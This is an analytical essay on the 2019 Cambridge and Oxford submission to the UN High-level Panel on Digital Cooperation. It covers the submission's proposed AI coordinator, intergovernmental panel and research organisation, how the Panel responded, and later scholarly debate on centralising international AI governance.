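# The 2019 Cambridge and Oxford proposal to the United Nations for international AI governance

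## The submission, its authors and the UN panel it addressed

International AI governance means managing AI across borders through treaties, technical standards, shared principles and the organisations that maintain them. Little of it existed in early 2019, and no UN body dealt only with AI. Governments, companies and researchers had written more than a dozen sets of AI principles, and a few older bodies had begun to adapt their own rules, for instance by updating the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic to cover self-driving cars.

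In February 2019, seven researchers from Cambridge and Oxford, including Kemp and Cihon, proposed that the United Nations fill the gap in international AI governance. Their paper, *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation: A Proposal for International AI Governance* (hereafter "the submission"), is roughly 1,500 words long and has three parts. The first lists the problems AI poses for states, the second gives advice on principles, and the third sets out options for governance: a coordinator of international AI law, an intergovernmental scientific panel and a public research organisation. The submission is a sketch, with no budget, draft statute or estimate of how likely any of the problems are.

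Four of the seven gave their affiliation as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge University centre for research on threats to humanity's survival: Luke Kemp, Haydn Belfield, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zoe Cremer. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Jade Leung wrote from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which housed a group called the Center for the Governance of AI. (CSER's web page for Kemp and colleagues' report names only six authors, without Cremer, but the text itself carries all seven names.)

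In comments under Kemp and colleagues' text on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, CSER's executive director explained why the centre responds to open calls for evidence. He called them "noisy processes" and a poor way to influence policy on controversial topics. He thought they were useful mostly for reputation, since officials can more easily justify spending time with a centre that has already done well in such a process. The submissions he had worked on tended to summarise published research and make recommendations that few people would dispute. Occasionally they were also meant to keep a contested possibility open for discussion, such as artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level abilities in all areas).

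### The Digital Cooperation Panel and its call for contributions

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in July 2018. Its co-chairs were Melinda Gates, of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, and Jack Ma, executive chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The Panel had 20 members from government, business, universities, civil society and the technical community, including the economist Jean Tirole and Nanjira Sambuli of the World Wide Web Foundation. All served in a personal capacity, so none could commit a government or company to anything.

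The Panel could only advise, even if it accepted the submission in full. Its terms of reference gave it nine months to write a report with "actionable recommendations" for the Secretary-General. It also had to avoid duplicating existing forums for digital cooperation and to respect fully current UN structures and the "prerogatives" of states, industry and the technical community. The terms are available from the Internet Governance Forum, a UN forum for debate on internet policy.

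Those instructions were awkward for anyone who wanted a new UN body. Ermert (2018), in *UN Panel Starts Consultations On Digital Cooperation*, reported from an online town hall on 1 October 2018 that the Panel was not looking to set up new bodies on digital issues and did not intend to address treaties or conventions. Four months later the Cambridge and Oxford researchers recommended both new institutions and help for new treaties. A rule against duplication still left room for a body where no forum existed, and the researchers argued that international governance had gaps, for instance on surveillance and cyberwarfare. Jovan Kurbalija, one of the two executive directors of the Panel's secretariat, also told the town hall that the Panel meant to go beyond internet governance to subjects such as AI, so the proposal's topic was within its interests.

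The civil society groups that signed the Association for Progressive Communications' *Open letter on the establishment of the UN Secretary General's High-Level Panel* welcomed the chance to connect UN processes that had run in isolation from each other. But they doubted that nine months was realistic for the panel's mandate, which ranged from development to cyber conflict.

The Panel still consulted widely. Its call for contributions, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) republished as *'Call for Contributions' by the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2018), ran from 8 October 2018 to 31 January 2019. The Panel asked three questions, none of which mentioned AI: which values and principles should underpin digital cooperation, how stakeholders could cooperate better, and how they could do so in areas such as data, human rights online and digital security. Each answer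 could be up to 1,000 words. The questions followed the three tracks of work the Panel had agreed on after its first meeting in September, according to a fact sheet published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

By the close of the call, 167 stakeholders had sent written submissions. *The Panel's Engagement*, the Panel's account of the process on the Internet Governance Forum's site, gives that figure and lists 125 meetings, workshops, visits and other activities. In total, the Panel dealt with more than 4,000 people from 104 states and many organisations, including 188 think tanks and academic institutions. The researchers were therefore competing with many others for its attention. Of about 1,200 core participants, 39% came from North America or Europe and 7% from Southeast and East Asia; 40% were women and 3% were under 30. The Panel conceded that it "did not wholly avoid a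 skew towards male and Western voices".

The submission appears to answer this call. The heading of its second part, "What Values and Principles Should Underpin Cooperation?", repeats the Panel's first question nearly word for word. The University of Copenhagen's record gives the submission's publication date as 1 February 2019, one day after the call closed, while CSER's page gives 26 February. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, cite a copy on the Panel's website, in a folder for February 2019. The Panel evidently received the text and posted it, but given these dates, it is unclear whether the Panel counted it among the 167. Either date is also rather late in the process, because the Panel had planned to start writing its report in January.

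### A "regime" for AI

The researchers wanted the Panel to support a "regime" under the UN. The word has a technical sense in the study of international relations. Cihon and two others of the seven later took their definition from the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who defined a regime as the set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, written or unwritten, around which the expectations of states and other actors converge in one area of international relations. Trade is the standard example. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) expect each other to extend the same terms to all fellow members, and they plan their own policies accordingly.

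On this definition, a regime is not an organisation and can exist without a central body. Kemp and colleagues, however, wanted a "dedicated, legitimate and well-resourced regime" and suggested that it might take the form of a UN agency, so they had an institution in mind as well as shared expectations.

They also borrowed four tests for the regime from academic work on responsible innovation. It should be inclusive, with room for stakeholders other than states; anticipatory, looking ahead to new capabilities and their effects; responsive to changes in the technology and its uses; and reflexive, criticising and revising its own principles.

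### Near-term and long-term problems

Because the Panel had asked about digital cooperation in general, the researchers explained why they were writing about AI alone. They argued that digital cooperation "will rise or fall" by how people use AI, and that the effects will spread well beyond the digital realm into economies, law and relations between states. They acknowledged benefits such as better transport and medicine, a faster move to renewable energy, and better monitoring of whether states keep to international law. But they called AI a dual-use technology, one that serves harmful purposes as readily as good ones.

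They sorted the problems by date. The near-term ones come from systems that already existed in 2019 or that they expected within five years, which is to say by early 2024. There are eight:

- keeping effective human oversight where AI enters military technology, decision support and infrastructure
- biased or unjust algorithms
- opaque algorithms
- cybercrime with the help of AI
- cyberwarfare with the help of AI
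- the safety and regulation of autonomous vehicles
- privacy and surveillance
- computational propaganda, or the automated manipulation of opinion

The long-term list is shorter and has no dates. The first item is widespread job loss, which could deepen inequality and unsettle politics within and between countries. The next is military advances that upset the balance of forces or merely leave states unsure who is stronger. Kemp and colleagues named "strategic miscalculation" as the danger of that uncertainty. Two states that misjudge each other's strength can end up in a war that neither would have chosen with better information.

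The last item is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the researchers define as an AI system that can, without help, match an average person on most tests of cognitive skill and most economically valuable work. They wrote that such a system could do catastrophic damage, through accident or strategic misuse, if it is not "value-aligned with wider society". A system aligned only with its owner may faithfully carry out that owner's wishes and still be a danger to everybody else.

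HLMI has no settled meaning, even among these authors. A year later, Cihon and colleagues used a stricter definition, under which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that drafts contracts and reads X-rays about as well as an average person would count towards the 2019 definition, but it would not meet the stricter one while specialists still did the work better or at lower cost. An institution told to prepare for HLMI would therefore have less time under the 2019 definition.

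The submission gives two reasons for governing biased algorithms and HLMI under one regime. The first is that the way states handle the near-term problems will shape which policies and technologies are available later, a point Ó hÉigeartaigh had made with Stephen Cave in a journal article that January. The second is that the long-term effects "could dwarf other concerns". Taken alone, the first reason would favour handling today's problems well and leaving later ones until later, while the second would favour putting the long term first. Together they support the researchers' conclusion that near-term and long-term issues "need to be governed in tandem".

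Cihon and colleagues recount a good example, from environmental treaties, of an early choice that shaped later ones; the submission itself gives none. A convention on air pollution across borders set targets and timetables for its members. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer drew on that approach, the Kyoto Protocol on climate drew on Montreal, and most countries still frame their pledges under the Paris Agreement in the same way. If AI follows a similar course, a loose definition of human oversight that diplomats accept for today's weapons could still be in force when much more capable weapons arrive. Early mistakes would also last, so the argument gives states a reason to take care over the first institutions as well as to start soon.

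Much of the diagnosis summarises work from the researchers' own circle, and a sceptical Panel member would have found assertions and references in it rather than evidence. For fuller accounts, the researchers pointed to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which FHI and CSER had helped to publish, an FHI research agenda by Allan Dafoe, and a list of 14 policy challenges from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. This reliance on existing work fits the CSER director's description of what such submissions are for, as does the placement of HLMI, the most contested item, at the end of the second list.

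### Advice on principles

The second part of the submission is more modest and closer to what the Panel had asked for. Many sets of AI principles already existed by 2019, and most agreed that AI should serve the common good, do no harm, leave human rights intact and respect fairness, privacy and autonomy. Kemp and colleagues advised the Panel to compile and categorise the existing sets, and did not propose one of their own. They also argued that somebody needed to study the conflicts between principles to work out rules that hold up in practice and could inform later negotiations on a binding text.

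They gave no example of such a conflict, but bank lending offers one. A bank needs to know its applicants' ethnicity to check whether its lending software treats ethnic groups fairly, but a strict privacy rule may forbid it to collect that information. Nearly every list of principles includes both "fairness" and "privacy" without specifying which should give way, so a government can sign up to both without deciding between them.

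The researchers suggested that AI policy could draw on existing law, including the general principles of international law and the "polluter pays" principle from environmental protection. They wrote that those who create externalities (costs that fall on outsiders) should pay both for the damage and for managing it.

Suppose a company in one country sells a voice-cloning service, and fraudsters use it to impersonate relatives and empty bank accounts in three other countries (this example is not in the submission). Currently, the victims and their banks bear the losses, and foreign police forces pay for the investigation. Under a polluter-pays rule, the company would have to compensate the victims and their banks and help pay for detecting cloned voices. Much of the principle's appeal is that the company would then have a financial reason to check its customers before the harm occurred.

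The same case shows where the polluter-pays principle becomes difficult to apply to AI. A factory discharges its own waste, whereas here the harm depends on a criminal's decision. The polluter might be the fraudster, the company that sold the service or the laboratory that trained the underlying model, and a court would need some way to divide the costs among them. The submission says only that such principles "could be retrofitted" to AI and does not address how a court would do this.

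The researchers took four values from bioethics: autonomy, beneficence (using AI for the common good), non-maleficence (making sure AI does not cause harm or violate human rights) and justice. These overlap heavily with existing principles, so they add less than the legal precedents do.

At the end of this part, Kemp and colleagues conceded that "some specialization" of governance by domain was unavoidable and that the rules for autonomous vehicles, for example, might develop separately from those for weapons. They asked only for steps to make the separate regimes reinforce each other rather than clash.

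## The case for a dedicated UN regime with three parts

Although Kemp and colleagues accepted that AI rules would differ by domain, they still wanted one institution at the centre. They gave it four objectives:

- coordination: to align and encourage AI work under existing treaties and organisations
- comprehensive coverage: to fill gaps in international governance, such as AI-enabled surveillance, cyberwarfare and the use of AI in decision-making
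- cooperation over competition: to get AI groups to collaborate across borders on projects for the public good
- collective benefit: to ensure responsible development and a fair distribution of the gains

The submission contains little about why governments could not pursue these aims separately. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues made that case more fully in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). National regulation may fail to protect a country even within its own territory, because people can use AI products from abroad and accidents and misuse cross borders. Governments also hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind rivals. Inconsistent rules can make developers unwilling to export, and many of the societies with the most to gain from AI lack the computing power and training to use it well.

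A government that regulates alone bears the full burden of regulation but gets only part of the protection. If its rivals accept the same rules, it gets more protection and has less reason to fear falling behind. This is probably the best argument for a shared regime, and it applies to both the near-term and long-term problems on the researchers' list.

### Three legal forms

The researchers suggested three forms the regime could take and gave an existing body as an example of each. They did not compare these forms, which differ greatly, or choose between them.

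| | Specialised agency | Related organisation | Subsidiary body of the General Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | World Health Organization (WHO) | World Trade Organization (WTO) | UN Environment Programme (UNEP) |
| Founding instrument | A treaty between states, plus an agreement with the UN | A separate treaty | A General Assembly resolution |
| Membership | States that accept its charter | Governments that negotiate entry with existing members | No separate treaty to join |
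| Funding | Assessed dues and voluntary contributions | Dues from its own members | Mostly voluntary contributions |
| Power over states | Can adopt treaties, which bind the states that ratify them | Binding rules and a system for settling disputes | Can recommend measures and convene talks |

The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards, is a good example of how much a specialised agency can demand of its members. Under its 1919 constitution, a state joins by formally accepting the obligations of membership and must give two years' notice to leave. It normally loses its vote if it falls two years behind on its dues. Once the ILO's annual conference adopts a convention, each member has at most 18 months to put the text before its legislature or other competent authority, but the convention binds only members that ratify it. If a member breaks a convention it has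 ratified, other members, employers' associations and trade unions can complain. The ILO's Governing Body may publish a union's or employers' complaint if the government's reply is unsatisfactory, and it can appoint a commission of inquiry when another state complains. These powers work mostly by embarrassing governments, but they exceed any that UNEP has.

The General Assembly can create a subsidiary body quickly, by a vote, without waiting for national parliaments to ratify a treaty. However, the body then depends on voluntary contributions from governments, as UN programmes do, according to the United Nations.

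The WTO is a slightly odd example for researchers who wanted a regime "under the UN". UNCTAD notes that the WTO has no duty to report to the General Assembly and contributes to the UN's work only on an ad hoc basis. An AI body modelled on it could have strong rules and start with a small, willing membership, but the UN would have little say over it.

### The coordinator

The coordinator would align the rules that older bodies were already adapting to AI. Besides the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the researchers named the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which regulates shipping, and two Council of Europe conventions, one on cybercrime and the other on the automatic processing of personal data. Kemp and colleagues complained that many such efforts were "fragmented in membership and functions".

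Suppose a firm sells remote-control software for both cargo ships and lorries (this example is not in the submission). Shipping officials might decide that one operator on shore may supervise five vessels, while road transport officials require one operator per vehicle and define "operator" differently. Neither group has to consult the other. A coordinator with no power to overrule either group could still compare the drafts early, point out the conflict and propose a common definition.

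The UN's Chief Executives Board, which brings together the heads of UN organisations, was already drafting an AI strategy for the whole UN system. The researchers welcomed this work and wanted it strengthened, but they also suggested a separate coordinator to "catalyse" treaties on neglected issues.

They cited two precedents, which imply rather different institutions. UNEP brings governments together and helps them draft environmental agreements, including the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, though it has struggled to coordinate treaties once they exist. The WTO is an umbrella body that has housed a family of trade agreements under one set of institutions since the mid-1990s. A UNEP for AI could begin work alongside the IMO and the Council of Europe without taking anything from them. An umbrella body would require much more of states, which would have to place new or existing agreements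 under its authority. Kemp and colleagues suggested it only for "new institutions", so the IMO would presumably have kept its independence.

### The Intergovernmental Panel on AI

A coordinator needs to know which issues are neglected and how soon they will matter. The researchers saw a "dire need" to measure and forecast AI progress, and they proposed the Intergovernmental Panel on AI (IPAI) to do it. The panel would examine what AI systems might be able to do across cognitive and economic tasks, review where organisations use algorithms to make decisions, analyse emerging techniques, and explore future effects, such as those on employment. The researchers wanted it to produce a full assessment every three years, with quick special reports in between.

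France and Canada had announced their own panel two months earlier. The researchers hoped that, if it succeeded, it would grow into a truly intergovernmental body and take on missing subjects such as weapons control, but it developed differently. A panel that left out weapons could not have addressed two of the researchers' main concerns, human oversight of military AI and wars that begin through miscalculation.

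The proposed name recalls the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which Ho and colleagues list as a precedent for a similar body. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess published studies for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A full round usually takes more than five years. But a government that has approved each sentence finds it hard to reject the findings afterwards, and I think this is the main reason to want an intergovernmental panel rather than a committee of eminent professors. The UN's later panel instead has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*.

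The IPAI would have had a harder job than the IPCC. A three-year cycle would have left little time for line-by-line approval, yet AI can change a lot in three years, so the quick special reports would probably have mattered more than the full assessments. The IPCC can also rely on a large published literature. Ho and colleagues warn that governments may politicise the work of a panel on advanced AI, and that scientific research on the subject is limited. The IPAI would therefore have had to commission measurements as well as review existing research.

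### The UN AI Research Organisation

The third body, the UN AI Research Organisation (UNAIRO), would build AI itself, with pooled government money. Its main task would be to develop technology in the public interest, including systems that help meet the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets on poverty, health and the environment. Its secondary task would be basic research to improve AI techniques in the "safest, careful and responsible environment possible". The researchers hoped to draw talented people into cooperating on technologies for global benefit.

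The public-interest task addresses a market failure. A tool that diagnoses cassava disease from a cheap phone may be worth a great deal to farmers who can pay almost nothing for it, so companies have little reason to build it. Ho and colleagues also observe that frontier development may not focus on global needs. They add that gaps in education and infrastructure can prevent poorer societies from using a system even when they have access to it, and a laboratory cannot fix that by itself.

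The case for the secondary task is weaker. Research that improves AI techniques makes AI more capable even when a careful laboratory does it, and other laboratories could use the results less carefully. Ho and colleagues keep the functions apart by proposing a public-private partnership to spread access to AI and a separate project for safety research, with the particle physics laboratory CERN among its precedents. They doubt the safety project would get adequate access to companies' models and suggest that moving safety researchers out of the leading companies may not be worthwhile. UNAIRO would have faced the same problem with talent, since researchers who joined it could no longer influence how a company builds its systems.

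### Votes for groups other than states

Kemp and colleagues suggested following the ILO's model of representation and voting to make the regime inclusive. Each ILO member sends four voting delegates to the annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Governments must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the most representative organisations in the country. Every delegate votes individually, so a trade unionist can vote against her own government. To preserve the balance, if a government fails to nominate one of its two non-government delegates, the other may speak but not vote.

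The ILO has 187 member states, according to IndustriALL (2018), a global trade union federation. If every delegate voted, there would be 748 votes: 374 from governments, 187 from employers and 187 from workers. An ordinary decision would need 375, so governments voting together would be one vote short. A convention needs two thirds of the votes cast, or 499, so governments would need another 125 from employers and workers. Governments and workers together would have 561, enough to pass a convention even if every employer opposed it. To block one, employers would need 63 votes from the other two groups.

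In June 2026 the ILO's conference voted on rules that directly concern AI, adopting Convention No. 193, on work through digital platforms, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that employers' representatives and a few governments had pressed for more flexible rules, while workers' representatives and most governments wanted stronger protections. The convention requires companies to tell workers about automated systems that monitor or evaluate them. Workers can request a written explanation and a review, with human involvement, of significant automated decisions against them, such as suspension from the platform.

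The 406 votes are more than governments hold in total, so at least 32 must have come from employers or workers. The convention also fills part of a gap the researchers had named, the use of AI in decision-making. This counts against their wider argument, because an existing agency filled that part without a dedicated AI regime.

The submission mentions only states and "other critical stakeholder group representatives", without specifying which groups would vote on AI or what share of the votes each would have. If each of the 193 UN members sent two delegates from government, one from AI companies and one from civil society, governments would hold 386 of 772 votes, exactly half. Adding a delegate for researchers would bring the total to 965 and cut the governments' share to 40%. The other three groups could then win any ordinary vote even if every government opposed them, which few governments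 would accept.

Choosing the groups is also harder for AI than for labour. Every country has employers and workers, but few have a company that develops leading AI systems. In most delegations, the company seat would go to a firm that buys AI from abroad, and its interests may be closer to consumers' than to developers'.

### Surveillance as an illustration

The submission does not follow any problem through all the proposed bodies. As an illustration, suppose states had treated AI-enabled surveillance, which the researchers listed as a gap, the way they treated damage to the ozone layer.

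The ozone case began in 1974, when the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina published the hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Industry challenged it for years. Estimates of the damage fluctuated widely as new research came in, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Vienna Convention at 40*. Government and other experts adopted a plan of action in March 1977, and UNEP's Governing Council set up a scientific committee that May. By October 1981 the committee had an assessment that 13 governments, several UN agencies and the Chemical Manufacturers' Association accepted. UNEP passed it to the people drafting a treaty.

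On surveillance, the IPAI could count the police forces that use face recognition, measure how often the software misidentifies people from different ethnic groups, and trace which companies export it. It could publish a special report within months of a scandal. A government would find it harder to dismiss the findings as activism if the vendors' trade association had accepted them.

The coordinator would then take over. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) lists seven rounds of talks between January 1982 and January 1985, with participants from 50 states and several industry bodies. Finland, Norway and Sweden supplied a draft for the opening session. An AI coordinator could similarly look for a few willing governments to draft a first text on surveillance. It would also check what the Council of Europe's convention on personal data already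 covers, so the drafters did not duplicate or contradict it.

The ozone negotiators could not agree on limits for CFCs. The European Economic Community's expert proposed a cap on production capacity. His American counterpart objected that the cap was so far above current production that irreparable damage might occur before it had any effect, and wanted a choice of measures that would cut emissions sooner. The convention that states adopted in Vienna in March 1985 therefore committed them only to research, monitoring and information exchange. Türkiye's Directorate of Climate Change, in *Vienna Convention*, describes it as a framework without binding controls or targets. Twenty states signed at the time. Binding limits came in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, and every country has since ratified both treaties.

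A surveillance convention on this pattern might at first only require states to report their purchases and exports of surveillance systems, share research and meet regularly. A later protocol could ban exports to police forces that no court supervises. Meanwhile, UNAIRO could develop substitutes, such as software that counts people in a railway station without identifying them.

The pattern is encouraging because states agreed to act before the science was certain, but it is also slow. Eight years passed between the plan of action and the Vienna Convention, and another two and a half before the Montreal Protocol. At the same pace, a process that began in February 2019 would lead to a framework convention in 2027 and binding limits in 2029.

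A more serious difference is that many governments want surveillance and pay for it, whereas none wanted a thinner ozone layer. The harm also falls largely on their own residents, so other states have less reason to press them. Better evidence from an IPAI would not change those interests. Export rules therefore look more promising than rules on domestic use, because a few supplier states could agree to them without the buyers' consent.

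### What the proposal leaves open

The lack of a budget matters most for UNAIRO. The coordinator and the IPAI might be fairly cheap, particularly if scientists volunteered as they do for the IPCC. UNAIRO could cost far more, depending on what it built. Software for crop disease needs modest computing power, but Ho and colleagues note that staying at the cutting edge of AI takes significant funding. Voluntary contributions, the usual source of money for a body like UNEP, would be unreliable funding for a laboratory that has to buy hardware and keep its staff for years.

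The researchers also did not explain how to enforce the binding agreements they wanted on some issues, including how to detect a breach and what would happen to a state that committed one. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring to be very difficult across major geopolitical divides, although they think rival powers may share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

The submission's only remark on access to information is that the way the Franco-Canadian panel obtains it "needs careful design". Companies hold much of the information an IPAI would need about new capabilities, and a request to governments might not produce it. UNEP's ozone committee dealt with a similar problem by giving the chemical industry a seat. An AI panel could offer companies the same arrangement in return for data, but this would give them influence over its conclusions.

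Finally, the researchers did not explain why the leading AI powers would join. Their proposals contain possible inducements, such as reserving UNAIRO's systems for members of the regime. Ho and colleagues speculate that shared development or access might encourage participation in this way. That would attract countries without strong AI industries more than it would the United States or China.

The ILO reserves ten of the 28 government seats on its Governing Body for members "of chief industrial importance", an arrangement better suited to large powers. An AI body could likewise reserve seats for the states with the most advanced AI. But a seat does not guarantee consent, and Human Rights Watch reports that the United States voted against Convention No. 193.

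## The case for looser arrangements, and how the submission was received

The Digital Cooperation Panel published its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, in June 2019. The panel gave the Secretary-General three looser models for digital cooperation in general, with AI as one subject among many, and asked him to consult widely on them. It did not recommend an AI agency.

### The Panel's answer

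Under "IGF Plus", the Internet Governance Forum would remain a place for debate but gain several new units. One of them, a policy incubator, would check whether existing rules already covered reported gaps in regulation. If not, it would gather interested parties to draft a proposal for governments or other bodies with the power to adopt it. This resembles half of the role the submission gave its coordinator, that of prompting new treaties, although the incubator would handle every digital issue rather than only AI.

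The second model, distributed co-governance, is based on the groups that set the internet's technical standards. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society would form a network around each issue and write norms for it. Support platforms would host these networks, and a loose "network of networks" would connect them. Governments could turn the norms into law but would not have to.

The digital commons model borrows from how states manage space, the oceans and the climate. Work would proceed on separate tracks, each led by a UN agency, a forum, or a consortium of companies or universities. Participants would meet regularly to combine the results into guidelines, with light coordination from the UN.

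Any of the three could produce a sensible rule on exports of face recognition software, but a supplier state that disliked the rule could ignore it. An annex to the report favours "polycentric" decisions, made by many centres without top-down control, which is nearly the opposite of what Kemp and colleagues had asked for.

However, the Panel may have ruled out an AI agency before anyone there read the proposal. Four months before the submission, it had announced that it was not looking to set up new bodies.

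One of the Panel's recommendations, 3C, covers AI. The Panel wanted autonomous systems designed so that people can explain the systems' decisions and answer for their use. Audits and certification schemes would check AI systems against engineering and ethical standards, which governments would develop with other stakeholders. The Panel also opposed leaving life-and-death decisions to machines.

This overlaps with the submission's near-term list, which includes human oversight and opaque algorithms. But more than a dozen sets of AI principles already covered similar topics, so the overlap is poor evidence of influence. The report's 214 endnotes credit some of the written contributions to the Panel, but not this one. The report's drafters could have used the submission without crediting it, but the notes contain no evidence that they did.

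### What the researchers expected from it

The researchers did not claim much influence. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked whether CSER had evidence that its advice had mattered to an entire panel, or even to one member. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the seven authors and the CSER director who called such consultations noisy, replied that it was hard to separate a submission's effect from the effects of the Cambridge and Oxford names, the researchers' academic record, and meetings with officials that would have happened anyway.

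A second reply on Kemp and colleagues' post noted that the submission was too recent to have had a visible effect. The commenter also gave some evidence that this and earlier submissions had probably been well received, which was a pleasant surprise. But a submission can be well received without affecting the final report, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had named reputation as the benefit of these exercises.

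The commenter also wondered whether other organisations were giving contradictory advice. Ó hÉigeartaigh had not read most of the other submissions to such calls, but he recalled some that dismissed or ridiculed existential risk from AI as conceptually nonsensical. He said that when his own submissions mentioned advanced AI, the aim was typically to counterbalance that view rather than promote action.

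### Three of the authors weigh centralisation

The submission did not address whether AI needs a central institution at all. Three of its seven authors took up that question in the paper they presented in February 2020. In it, Cihon and colleagues cite the submission as a call for "specialised, centralised intergovernmental agencies". This slightly overstates the submission, which offered its bodies as options and accepted separate rules for separate domains. The paper also cites three works for the opposite view, that standards or existing treaties might be enough. Cihon wrote one of these and Ó hÉigeartaigh, another of the seven, co-wrote a second, so the seven evidently did not share a single position.

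The citation shows that the submission fed into its own authors' research. How far scholars outside the group have cited it is unclear.

Cihon and colleagues define centralisation as placing an issue under the authority of a single umbrella body, and they treat it as a matter of degree. Their first argument for it is political power. The WTO is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. A central AI body with comparable power could influence organisations it does not control, and if it had its own forecasters, it could act on their warnings across the whole field.

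A single body would also be cheaper to take part in. Governments have to travel to separate meetings and file separate reports for hundreds of environmental agreements, some of which overlap, and poorer states struggle to afford this. Cihon and colleagues saw the same problem starting in AI, where civil society groups faced simultaneous meetings around the world and each organisation had to hire its own machine learning experts, who were scarce.

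However, central institutions take a long time to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues add that talks on a new technology tend to take longer when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments, both of which are true of AI.

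Such a body may be brittle once it is built. Lobbyists have only one target, and a public failure could discredit later, better proposals. Cihon and colleagues cite the ILO, which had great difficulty reforming its participation and rule-making in the 1990s. This example is a problem for the submission because the ILO is its model for voting. A voting system that guarantees each group a share also gives each group a reason to resist changes to the shares. But Cihon and colleagues also answer the lobbying argument, noting that when there are many parallel institutions, powerful actors can send representatives to all of them and small actors cannot.

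There is also a trade-off between how many states join an agreement and how much its rules demand of them. The negotiators of the Paris Agreement kept legal obligations few so that the United States could join without Senate approval. This left every other party with a weaker agreement, and the United States later withdrew anyway. Cihon and colleagues expect that a central AI body would likewise have to either restrict its membership or accept weaker powers. They think smaller treaties on single topics, such as testing standards for autonomous weapons, might avoid this problem because powerful states might sign them one at a time.

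They are less sure about forum shopping, where states or companies pick the body most likely to give them what they want. Rich countries used it to move intellectual property rules from UNCTAD towards the WTO over the protests of developing countries. Campaigners against landmines also used it when they left a stalled UN process and obtained a ban through a separate treaty. The tactic mostly serves the powerful, but prohibiting it would also have kept the landmine campaign in the stalled UN process.

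Companies choose among forums too. Leading AI firms sat on an expert group at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, but did not seem to give the Internet Governance Forum the same priority. Cihon and colleagues also point out that the forum has no mandate to consolidate even principles, let alone negotiate agreements. This is a serious problem for IGF Plus, which would build on a forum that the most important companies could neglect without losing much.

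A central body can improve coordination by reducing conflicting mandates, but separate bodies can sometimes align themselves. The WTO, for example, grew out of an earlier trade agreement and many regional and sectoral deals. Some scholars go further and argue that polycentric arrangements are more creative, because different groups can start early, try different policies and copy what works. However, the trade deals took decades to come together, and Cihon and colleagues doubt that a free market in institutions would work well for AI, since a few powers hold most of the computing capacity and expertise.

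A second paper, *Fragmentation and the Future* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), applies the same trade-offs to the possible development of high-level machine intelligence. It reaches much the same conclusion, that a well-designed central regime for a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation.

### Hydrofluorocarbons and the limits of UNEP

The submission cited UNEP as a precedent for the coordinator it proposed, but one of the most striking coordination failures that Cihon and colleagues describe is in UNEP's own field.

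After the Montreal Protocol limited CFCs, many makers of refrigerators and air conditioners switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs contain no chlorine and do not destroy ozone, and the treaty encouraged their use. But they are potent greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide.

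In 1997 the Kyoto Protocol, part of a separate climate convention, included HFCs among the gases whose emissions rich countries had to limit. The ozone treaty was now promoting gases that the Kyoto Protocol was meant to restrain. UNEP hosted the ozone secretariat but had no authority over the climate convention. Cihon and colleagues note that no rule requires environmental treaties to hand anything over to UNEP when they overlap or compete.

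From 2009 several governments proposed using the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs. Others, including India and China, objected for years, partly because they argued that gases harmless to ozone belonged in the climate talks. States agreed to the phase-down in October 2016, in the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol (Cihon and colleagues date it to 2015). The amendment took effect in 2019 and gives most developing countries until 2045 to cut their HFC use by 80%. Nearly 19 years passed between Kyoto and Kigali, although the conflict was obvious from the text of the two treaties.

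AI rules could conflict in a similar way. Suppose a privacy body encourages companies to run AI models on customers' phones, so that personal data stays on the phone, while a security body wants companies to monitor how people use the same models. Both would be doing their jobs well. A coordinator on the UNEP model could point out the conflict in its first year but be unable to settle it.

The case also supports the kind of self-correction that defenders of looser arrangements have in mind, because states solved the problem by amending one of the existing treaties, without any umbrella body. Part of the delay came from disputes over who would pay for new equipment and how long poorer countries would get. A more powerful UNEP might have forced states to confront these disputes earlier, but they would still have had to settle them.

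### Where the disagreement lies

Critics of central regulation say that AI is a collection of technologies with different risks in different industries, rather than one policy area. Cihon and colleagues find this objection important but "not entirely convincing", because countries have energy and environment ministries even though those subjects also have unclear boundaries. A national cabinet can settle disputes over what each ministry covers, but no such authority exists between states, which weakens the analogy. Cihon and colleagues also use the environment as their example of decentralised governance at the international level.

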